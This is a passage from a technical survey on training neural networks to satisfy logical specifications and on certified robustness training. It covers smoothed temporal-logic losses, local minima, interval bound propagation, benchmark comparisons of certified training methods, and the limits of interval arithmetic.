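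Another possible explanation is that no path could satisfy the speed limit. The shortest route from (0, 0) through the four points to (1, 1) is about 2.99 long, so a path of fifty points needs a limit of at least 0.061 per step. The limit of 0.15 from the disc demonstration would be more than enough. Another demonstration's limit of 0.03 on each component of the velocity would make the task impossible.

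Each training step also took over 70 times as long with the nested formula as with the conjoined one. Chevallier and colleagues explain this with upper limits on the number of evaluations, which are t⁴ for the nested formula and 2t² for the conjoined one, where t is the number of time steps. For fifty steps these limits are 6.25 million and 5,000, a ratio of 1,250. The true ratio is smaller because each operator covers only later steps. There are 230,300 ways to choose four steps in order and 1,225 ways to choose two. The conjoined formula goes through the pairs twice, so the ratio is about 94.

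Much of this computation comes from how the program evaluates the formula rather than from the formula itself. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative: calculate the value of each part of a formula once per time step, store the list and pass it to the next operator. For "eventually" without a time window, one backward pass along the path is enough. Four nested operators over fifty steps would then take about 200 evaluations, so there would be little reason to loosen the formula for speed.

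In the second version of the experiment, a network produced the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, a spring-like equation that generates a whole path. This time the conjoined formula was enough to produce the double loop consistently. The network had also learned to imitate a demonstrated curve, so Chevallier and colleagues tested the effect of imitation by adding it to the point-based path and removing it from the movement primitive. They found that it had not contributed to the success.

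The representation changed what a gradient step does. In the point-based version every coordinate is a separate variable, so a pull on one sample moves only that sample. A parameter w of the movement primitive affects many positions pₜ at once, and its gradient adds up their contributions:

∂L/∂w = Σₜ (∂L/∂pₜ)(∂pₜ/∂w)

Pulling on one sample therefore bends the nearby part of the path. The spring also makes sudden spikes hard to produce, which removes many bad paths from the search.

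Chevallier and colleagues think the movement primitive succeeds because it favours gentle curves, and the layout of the points supports this explanation. Of the six orders that the conjoined formula allows, the intended one and its mirror image give the shortest routes, at 2.99, while the other four have lengths of 3.20 or 3.55. But the preference for gentle curves is not in the formula, so no theorem about the loss covers it. If a designer moved the points so that another order gave the gentler curve, the same formula and kind of network might well produce that order.

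### What theory says about finding good weights

Training is computationally hard in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights with the smallest squared error on a given data set is NP-hard even for a single ReLU, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero. Finding approximately the best weights is also NP-hard.

With a hidden layer, the problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, so it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proved this for networks whose connections can be chosen freely. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extended the result to the standard layout, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. According to *The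 Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even with two inputs and two outputs.

These results concern the hardest data sets, and the ∃ℝ result also concerns exact arithmetic. *Why ReLU?* (2026) also lists fast methods for restricted cases, such as networks of fixed width. So the theorems rule out a training method that is fast and always succeeds, unless the hard classes turn out to be easy, but they don't predict what gradient descent will do on an ordinary problem.

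In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied a more ordinary problem, in which a small network learns to copy another of the same size from normally distributed inputs. An exact copy is possible, but they proved that for every size from 6 to 20 hidden units, the loss has local minima that are not global.

Their proof starts from a point where gradient descent stalled. They used arithmetic with guaranteed accuracy to check that, at this point, the gradient is almost zero, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the loss is clearly above zero. Together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, these checks prove that a local minimum lies very close by. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. The chance of getting trapped was high and grew with network size.

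Safran and Shamir found far fewer spurious local minima when the trained network had one more hidden unit than the network it was copying, and none at the sizes they tried when it had two or more extra units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains how extra units can turn a minimum into a saddle, a point from which at least one direction leads down. One family of minima normally appears from dimension 6. With one extra unit it appears only from dimension 8, and with two it does not appear at all.

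A bad minimum is hard to detect even when training has reached it. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, in these networks, the curvature at bad minima becomes nearly identical to the curvature at global minima as the dimension grows.

Safran and Shamir cite a series of results showing that a network has no bad local minima if it is large enough compared with its data set. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, it can usually give each example an independent pattern of activity. The output weights alone can then fit every label, and finding them is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. Later theory shows that gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss close to zero if the network is wide enough.

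### Whether these results carry over to logical losses

The hardness results for fitting data also apply to training against a specification, because fitting data is a special case of satisfying one. A data set can be written as a conjunction of equations, each stating that the output for xᵢ is yᵢ, and DL2's loss for that formula is the sum of the absolute errors. A method that could always find weights to satisfy a formula would therefore also find an exact fit whenever one exists. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* reports earlier proofs that finding an exact fit is NP-hard for some networks with as few as three units.

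Training a network to meet a specification that must hold for all inputs in a region is even harder. For fixed weights, a computer can find the error on a data set by running the network on each example, but checking whether the specification holds throughout the region is itself the NP-complete verification problem.

The encouraging results only partly carry over. For a fixed list of inputs, they apply to many specifications that join comparisons with "and". If each comparison limits a weighted sum of the outputs, its violation is convex in those outputs. DL2's sum and the smooth maximum both preserve convexity, so the argument about the output weights still holds.

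An "or" in a specification can create a local minimum in the training loss that widening the network can't remove. Suppose a network's output for one fixed input is x, and the loss is min((x − 1)² + 0.3, (x + 1)²). At x = 1 the slope of the loss with respect to x is zero, so by the chain rule the gradient for every weight is also zero. A small change to the weights changes the output only slightly, and every output near 1 has a loss of at least 0.3. The weights are therefore at a local minimum, whatever the network's width. "Eventually" and "until" carry the same risk because they contain an "or" over time. So does a single comparison that keeps a path out of a disc, because the permitted region is not convex.

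The theory for a fixed data set doesn't cover regions of inputs, because no network can have more units than a region has points. Training with an attack uses a finite number of points at each step, but the theory doesn't cover this either, because the points move as the weights change. The theory also assumes that a loss of zero is possible, which is false when the data and the specification conflict.

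### Setting the weight of the logical loss

In such a conflict, the outcome depends on the weight η. In the Compound task, Chevallier and Whyte's path avoided the disc only after they raised the weight. Flinkow and colleagues' rescaling keeps the two gradients in proportion. If the gradients have equal length and do not point in exactly opposite directions, a small step against their sum improves both losses. Progress ends when they are exactly opposed, because improving one loss would then worsen the other.

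Training can stop at a point where the specification does not hold. With the prediction loss x² and the requirement x ≥ 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1. If the balancing rule scales them to exactly equal size, they cancel, so training that starts at 0.5 stays there and violates the requirement. Giving both aims equal influence is sensible if both are preferences, but a safety requirement should usually take priority.

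Constrained optimisation instead raises the requirement's weight for as long as the violation lasts. In the same example, η starts at 1 and grows by the remaining violation after each round of training. The first round ends at x = 0.5, so η becomes 1.5. The next two rounds end at x = 0.75 and x = 0.875, and the violation continues to halve each round as η approaches 2.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu et al., 2026) used a solver of this type to plan the path of a simulated wheeled robot, revising the weights every ten updates. Every smoothed constraint held to within 0.3 millimetres. Yet with the ordinary log-sum-exp approximation, the path cut 5.8 centimetres into a forbidden zone, because the smooth "or" inside "until" can count a false formula as satisfied. Adaptive weights can enforce the loss, but they can't correct this kind of error in it. With a version of the approximation shifted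 so that it never overestimates the robustness, the robot stayed 4.5 centimetres outside the zone.

The formula also distributes weight among the time steps, and long tasks can dilute it. Damera and colleagues simulated a robot arm that briefly enters the zone reserved for a person's reach and then waits beside it. If k samples lie in the zone with equal values and N harmless samples are better by a margin Δ, log-sum-exp gives the violating samples this share of the gradient:

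k / (k + N e^(−Δ/γ))

Each harmless sample takes only a small share, but N grows with the waiting time. As the task lengthened from 10 to 80 seconds, the share for the samples in the zone fell from 22% to 4%, even though the smoothing became sharper to keep the worst-case error constant. Damera and colleagues replaced log-sum-exp with sparsemax, which ignores samples far enough from the worst one, and the share stayed at 100%. On 40-second tasks, the median run first satisfied the specification after one update with sparsemax and after 17 with the shifted log-sum-exp.

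Sparsemax also has a drawback. A sample to which it assigns zero weight has no gradient, so the solver cannot detect when that sample is about to become critical.

### Searching beyond the nearest valley

Annealing starts with a large smoothing parameter γ, which merges separate local minima into one, and then reduces γ during training. Kapoor and colleagues call this common practice in deep learning, and Chevallier and colleagues propose it as future work for their loss.

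Annealing works on the "or" example. At γ = 2, the smooth version of min((x − 1)² + 0.3, (x + 1)²) has a single valley, lowest at −0.56. Gradient descent from 0.5 now leads there, and as γ shrinks, the lowest point moves to the correct answer, −1. But if the first parabola is four times as steep, 4(x − 1)² + 0.3, annealing fails. At γ = 10 the single lowest point is at 0.66, and as γ shrinks it moves to 1, where the loss is 0.3. Annealing then ends in the wrong valley from every start, including those from which plain gradient descent would have reached −1.

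Restarts are simpler, and they help training for the same reason they help an attack. In the original example, 52% of the starting points between −2 and 2 lead to −1, so five starts all fail only 2.6% of the time. But the method scales badly. If a task has twenty independent two-way choices and only one combination works, a random start has about a one in a million chance of being in the right valley.

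*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) shows that restarts can greatly speed up randomised motion planners, but those planners always succeed eventually even without restarts. Gradient descent may never succeed if it is stuck in a poor local minimum.

*STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) instead improves a group of candidate paths together. Each candidate follows its neighbours' gradients as well as its own, while a repulsive term keeps the candidates from all converging on the same local minimum. On the simple task of reaching a square without touching a circle, gradient descent on a single path still violated the specification after 200 iterations, with a robustness of −0.068. The best of ten candidates improved together reached a robustness of 0.108 after 20 iterations.

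Zheng and colleagues then tried four harder tasks with 100 random seeds. The group method succeeded on all four, while plain gradient descent failed on two, a narrow corridor shared by several robots and a 600-step route through many obstacles. They attribute these failures to gradient descent's sensitivity to the starting point and local minima. Since gradient descent failed from so many starting points, ten independent restarts would probably not have matched the group of ten.

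An exact solver avoids local minima by searching the discrete choices systematically, but it can be slow. In the same tests, one such solver solved only two of the four tasks, with ten hours allowed for each. On the corridor task, it returned a plan that satisfied its simplified version of the distances but violated the original specification.

Pries and colleagues combine the two approaches. They cover the free space with overlapping convex regions and build a graph whose routes represent every consistent set of choices about obstacles, goals and times. Their method alternates between using continuous optimisation to smooth the path and a shortest-route search through the graph to find the nearest permitted path. On their benchmarks, it was on average 4.7 times as fast as the previous best methods.

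The experiments with sparsemax, cooperating candidates and graphs all optimise one path at a time. Training a network is harder, because the same weights must work from many starting states. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) trains networks with reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards for its actions. It first proposes a time for each goal, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120. This turns the formula into a sequence of ordinary goals, so the network can be rewarded for progress at every step.

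Most of the benefit came from removing the plateau. On ten tasks for a point moving in the plane, the network succeeded 11.7% of the time when its only reward was the robustness of the finished path. Adding a penalty for broken constraints raised this to 46.9%, and also adding a reward for approaching the current goal raised it to 84.6%. The complete method reached 89.0%.

The search for good times could also go wrong. Choosing times only by the network's own estimates of success gave 53.8%, compared with 80.3% for random times, probably because the search narrowed too early. The best version mixed random times, times chosen using the estimates, and times that had worked before.

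Meng and colleagues also compared their method with a network trained directly on the gradient of a smooth robustness measure. That network did well with a robot arm and much worse with a drone, and it failed completely with a four-legged robot. A local minimum may not explain that failure, because Meng and colleagues suspect that the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the robot's real motion, which changes abruptly. Their own method reached 61.6% on the four-legged robot with one attempt per starting state, while the other methods could keep the best of ten. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and it excludes formulas with "or", where a wider network can't remove the local minima.

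## Training on a proven upper bound of the loss

Because an attack can miss the worst input in a region, certified training replaces it with a calculation. It computes a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the region, and gradient descent lowers that number. For any region:

loss at the attack's input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ computed bound

Reducing the proven upper bound eventually forces the true worst-case loss down, while reducing a lower bound may not. But the computed upper bound may be far above the true worst case, so training has to make the network easier to bound tightly as well as better at the task.

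### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Each range has a centre μ and a radius r. For the ε-ball around an image x₀, the input ranges are centred on x₀ and have radius ε.

A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

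Here |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. An input that moves by up to r can move the sum by up to |w| r, where w is its weight, and in the worst case all the inputs push the same way. A ReLU unit never decreases when its input grows, so it can be applied to the two ends of the range:

new lower end = relu(μ − r), new upper end = relu(μ + r)

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

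Suppose a network has two inputs, centred at 0.6 and 0.2, and each can vary by up to ε = 0.1. Its hidden units are h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7). The inputs to the relus have centres 0.4 and 0.1 and radius 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. If the correct class scores 2h₁ + h₂ and the only other class scores h₂, the correct score is at least 0.4 and the other at most 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that the network is robust in this region.

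The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy:

L = log(1 + the sum over the wrong classes of e^(wrong score − correct score))

This loss rises with every difference in the exponents, so replacing each difference with its upper bound gives an upper bound on the loss. In the example, the loss is 0.371 at the centre of the region and can't exceed log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.644 anywhere in it. Subtracting the scores before computing the range lowers the bound to 0.513, because the difference is then 2h₁, which is at least 0.4.

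The same method works for a logical loss. In DL2, for example, the loss for "and" and "or" never decreases when a violation grows, so an upper bound on each comparison's violation gives an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula. However, nearly all research on certified training concerns local robustness.

### A true property that intervals cannot prove

A network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0, so its output is at most 0.5. IBP gives each of the two units the range 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The difference has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its computed range is −1 to 1, and IBP fails to prove that the output is at most 0.5.

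Because a range describes each unit separately, the calculation loses the information that both units always have the same value. It allows for one unit to be at 1 while the other is at 0, which can never happen.

Splitting the region into three pieces is enough to prove the property. For x between −1 and 0, both units are 0 and the bound is exact. For x between 0 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 1, each unit's range is 0.5 wide, so the output is at most 0.5. Bounding each unit by straight lines in x also proves the property, without splitting. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. Subtracting one unit from the other cancels x/2 and leaves a range of −0.5 to 0.5.

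The simulated car's steering property has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The network's output has to cancel most of 2x − y to keep their sum within ±1.25. If interval arithmetic bounds the output and 2x − y separately, it adds their widths, and 2x − y alone has a range 19.5 wide over the permitted sensor readings. The proof needs a total width below 2.5, so it would have to divide the region into at least 64 equal squares.

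Certified training avoids some of these problems by changing the network. For example, the weights that produce relu(x) − relu(x) could all be set to zero, which would give the same function and an exact bound. Networks that compute nearly the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify, and training on the bound favours those that are easier to verify.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a digit classifier using adversarial attacks. It resisted AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, on 98.97% of images at ε = 0.1, but a leading verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A second network with the same architecture, trained partly on interval bounds, resisted the attacks on 98.55% of images, and the verifier proved robustness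 for 98.53%.

### What a low bound guarantees

If the cross-entropy bound for a region is below log 2, about 0.693, the network is proved robust there. The exponentials of the differences between each wrong score and the correct one then sum to less than 1, so every wrong score is below the correct one. With ten classes, a bound of log 10, about 2.303, or more means that the interval proof has failed. Between these values, one cannot tell from the bound whether the proof succeeds and has to check the ranges of the individual scores.

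The proof covers the ε-ball around one training example. It applies only to the weights used in the calculation, so a developer has to repeat the calculation after training.

A low upper bound on the loss around the training images doesn't guarantee a low loss around new ones, so researchers report certified accuracy on test images. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the class stays the same throughout the ε-ball. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

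The implementation of the calculation must also be sound. George and colleagues include interval and linear bounds in TorchLean so that Lean can check the resulting certificates against the same network definition that it runs.

### Making the training work

Interval bounds widen quickly with depth. If a unit has 100 inputs with equal radii and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, its radius is ten times that of each input. Several such layers make the bound useless at the start of training. Developers therefore start with unusually small weights, train for a while on the ordinary loss, and then raise ε gradually from zero.

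Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy, because the network has to keep all its ranges narrow. Most recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks.

SABR, from 2023, computes interval bounds for only a small part of the ε-ball. An attack finds a bad input, and SABR then places a small box around that input, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the ε-ball. A box with a tenth of the full radius gives much narrower bounds, so training needs to restrict the network less.

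MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attack's input) + α · (interval bound on the loss)

Suppose the input found by the attack has a loss of 0.5 and the interval bound is 40. With α = 0.01, the combined loss is 0.895. The true worst-case loss could be 0.6 or 20.

Neither method's loss is an upper bound on the true worst case, so a low value proves nothing about the full region. Both methods give up that guarantee during training to produce a network that a verifier can check afterwards. With the original MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, fast linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of test images, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.24%.

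Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes the attack part of MTL-IBP. It first trains a "teacher" network with attacks, then trains a new network to give each attacked picture the same class probabilities that the teacher gave the original. These probabilities set a finite target for the differences between class scores, whereas ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the best difference between their scores is log 8, or about 2.08.

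Certified accuracy is highest when the weight α is small but not too small. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

Comparisons between methods depend heavily on how carefully each was tuned. To address this, Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBench in 2025, which puts the main methods in one code base and tunes each by a systematic search. They obtained higher certified accuracy than the original papers reported, but often lower standard accuracy.

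*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, using 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. The result for each method is a Pareto front, a set of networks for which neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other.

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. All the networks have the same seven-layer design except SortNet, whose layers limit how fast the output can change. The retuned rows show whichever of the two published settings had the higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP combines intervals with linear bounds. CC-DIST also learns from a teacher, but copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

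| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned 2026 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned 2026 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
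| SABR, retuned 2026 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

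At ε = 2/255, where each pixel may shift by less than one per cent of its range, the best networks are certified on about 65% of CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy for a standard ReLU network is about 36%. On MNIST digits, AD-CERT reaches 99.25% standard and 98.53% certified accuracy at ε = 0.1, and 98.85% and 93.98% at ε = 0.3.

Training on a proven bound lowers standard accuracy substantially on photographs. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were above 95% in 2021, but a fairer comparison is with Melis and colleagues' teachers, which have the same seven-layer design and are also trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 9.5 percentage points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. The gap is 6.7 points on TinyImageNet and less than one point on MNIST.

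Weak verification explains little of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack failed on 36.69% of images and the verifier certified 35.84%, so the network's robustness is unresolved on less than 1% of images. On the other uncertified images, the network either misclassifies the original or has a known counterexample nearby. The gap between attack and verifier was much larger for the networks trained with QLL on attacks alone.

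Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks on every benchmark they tested, but the retuned results weaken that claim. MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more on TinyImageNet, at almost the same standard accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, plain IBP with good settings reaches 94.00%. Other differences are too small to interpret. In the retuning experiments, results varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points when only the random start changed, so AD-CERT's 0.49-point lead over retuned IBP at 8/255 may be chance.

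Tuning also complicates the comparison between AD-CERT and CC-DIST. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and settings at 2/255, CC-DIST certified 59.80% of images and AD-CERT 65.20%. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's published figure is 64.60%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

Results have improved at small tolerances, but at 8/255 *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* finds only marginal improvement since interval training began. SortNet reaches 40.39%, so the plateau around 35% is not a limit of the data set, though the same design does badly on the other two benchmarks.

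All these certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test results. When the retuning was repeated on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. This bias affects only the reported share of images that have a proof, and each individual proof is still valid.

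Measuring certified accuracy is also slow. The retuned results come from α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition according to Ladner and colleagues. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter bounds gave worse networks, which was unexpected because loose bounds force the network to be simpler than necessary. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and certified each one with the kind used to train it.

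The bounds differ in how they treat a ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative. IBP keeps only an interval. hBox also uses intervals for such units, but tracks all the others exactly. DeepZ encloses the unit between two parallel lines, like x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 in the example above. CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, uses the same upper line with whichever of two lower lines leaves the smaller area between them. The CROWN-IBP variant here uses intervals inside the network and CROWN for the final bounds.

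The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, in per cent. Tightness measures how many images each bound can certify on an ordinary network as ε grows.

| Bound | Tightness | Convolutional network | Fully connected network | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP variant | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | no | no |
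| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | no | no |

At least for hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP, the problem must be in the search for weights. With the best possible weights for IBP, hBox certifies at least as many images as IBP does. The best weights for hBox therefore can't be worse, but gradient descent fails to find them.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties. One is discontinuity, which means that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. Their example is the network relu(x + w) − relu(x + w), with x between −1 and 1 and one trainable number w. The true output is always 0. When w is between −1 and 1, the units may be on or off, so hBox uses ranges and its lower bound is −1 − w. Once w reaches 1, the units are always on, so hBox treats them exactly and the bound jumps from −2 to 0.

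Suppose we train w to raise this lower bound, starting at w = 0.9, where the bound is −1.9. Increasing w by 0.1 would make the bound exact. But the bound's slope is −1, so gradient descent reduces w until it reaches −1. The bound is exact there too, but only because both units are off for every input. In a larger network, switching units off like this would waste them.

CROWN's bound can jump when it switches the line it uses to bound ReLU from below. For relu(x + w) + 1, the lower bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. Even the interval bound is exact here.

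The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along a straight line, each IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN bound each unit with lines whose slopes depend on the ranges of earlier units. These slopes multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. For a network with three linear layers and 100 units per layer, the degree could be as high as 60,000. This is a worst case, but functions of this kind can have many local optima.

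Labelling each bound as continuous or sensitive does not fully explain the results. The CROWN-IBP variant is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it beats DeepZ on both networks and hBox on one of them, though each of those has only one of the two defects. A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that many large jumps can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter. Jovanović and colleagues widened the interval bounds before every ReLU by up to a fixed amount, either smoothly or in jumps. The bounds with jumps were always tighter than the smooth ones. With a widening of 1, the smooth version certified 80.0% of digits, a version with few jumps 81.8%, and the version with the most jumps 57.0%. With a widening of 2, the version with the most jumps certified 11.3%, about the level of guessing.

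Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified bounds to remove the defects, but fixing one property usually made another worse, and none of the bounds beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the bounds alone and smoothed the loss instead. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over weights near θ:

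L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + noise), where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ

They prove that the average is continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided that the original loss does not grow too fast.

In the hBox example, smoothing reverses the misleading slope near the jump. At w = 0.9 with σ = 0.2, some of the noisy values of w fall beyond 1, where the bound is better. The smoothed bound therefore has a slope of about +2.8 instead of −1, and training moves towards the jump. At w = 0 the jump is too far away to have much effect, and the slope is still about −1. A larger σ would extend the effect to weights further from the jump but could also hide the best weights.

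The average can't be computed exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its slope in two ways. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and needs no gradients, but each step takes 256 evaluations. RGS requires less computation and averages the gradients at two shifted points.

On a small MNIST network with ε = 0.1, ordinary gradient training certified 91.2% of images with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly. Training with PGPE certified 87.0% with intervals and 91.5% with DeepPoly. DeepPoly was also the best bound under PGPE in the other three settings tested. But at the larger values of ε, intervals with ordinary training certified more images than any bound with PGPE (77.2% against 74.3% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 25.7% against 22.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255).

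RGS made it possible to train somewhat larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network trained with DeepPoly and RGS reached 72.64% standard and 59.34% certified accuracy, compared with 70.60% and 56.36% for MTL-IBP. The seven-layer network used in the main benchmarks still took too much computation to train with DeepPoly, so smoothing has not produced the best overall results.

These experiments support the idea that tight bounds fail because they are hard to optimise, but they don't show which property makes them so. RGS averages ordinary gradients, which don't reflect jumps. In the hBox example, every gradient it could sample near w = 0.9 is −1 or 0, so it would still push w the wrong way. The success of RGS therefore suggests that discontinuity is not the whole problem. Balauca and colleagues also say there may be other causes.

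The paradox also has exceptions. On a smaller five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly without smoothing certified 53.16% of images, compared with 45.36% for IBP. The retuned CROWN-IBP also beats retuned IBP by 5 points at this tolerance. Loose bounds seem to have the greatest advantage at large tolerances, where Balauca and colleagues suspect the network needs stronger restrictions anyway.

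### What interval bounds can express

Better optimisation would not help if no suitable network existed. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that this can happen with only three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 should have negative outputs, and 0 should have a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so regions of radius below 1 around them don't overlap. Yet for every ReLU network, whatever its size or layout, there is some radius below 1 at which interval arithmetic cannot prove the right sign around all three points.

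The proof starts from the fact that such a network must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the regions meet. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them whose computed range contains that output. So some interval inside −1 to 1 has a computed range that includes 0, as does any region around 0 that contains this interval. Interval arithmetic therefore can't prove that the network's output is positive on such a region.

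The network 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, is robust because it has the right sign around all three points for every radius ε below 1. But around 0, interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and computes a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, so the proof fails once ε reaches 0.5.

The theorem depends on requiring every radius up to the midpoint. For a fixed radius of 0.9, this network works:

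f(x) = 1 − 6 · relu(x − 0.9) − 6 · relu(−x − 0.9)

When x is between −0.9 and 0.9, both units are exactly 0 and the computed output is exactly 1. When x is between 1.1 and 2.9, relu(x − 0.9) is at least 0.2, so the output is at most −0.2. The left side is the mirror image. In this design, any factor above 5 would work in place of 6. A radius of 0.99 would need a factor above 50, and no single finite factor is enough for every radius below 1.

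Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are points spaced 2 apart on a line, and the network must output exactly 1 and −1 in turn. For a fixed radius α of at most 1, interval arithmetic can't prove that such a network gives the right sign within α of every point once there are 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, the proof fails with nine points. A robust network with one hidden layer still exists for any number of points.

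This second limit does not apply to deeper networks. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier theorems that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired while their interval bounds remain almost exact, and that two hidden layers are enough. So if regions with different labels stay some distance apart, there is a network that interval arithmetic can verify, though it may be enormous. Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility theorem as an explanation for the low certified accuracy in practice. That seems too strong, because the benchmarks use one fixed ε and do not require regions to extend to the midpoint.

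More precise bounds also have limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study which continuous piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent so that the computed bounds are exact. For some of these functions, including convex ones with a single input, no ReLU network gives exact interval bounds. Tighter bounding methods allow exact bounds for more single-input functions, and can allow exponentially more networks that represent the same function.

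Baader and colleagues prove that, with several inputs, no construction gives exact bounds for the whole class of convex functions that never decrease in any input, even with the tightest method that bounds each ReLU separately. However, a proof does not need exact bounds. If the true margin is 0.3, a bound that is off by 0.2 still proves the property.

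## Proving a property of the trained network and retraining when the proof fails

When bounds computed in a single pass fail to prove a property, a complete verifier splits the problem and bounds each part again, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

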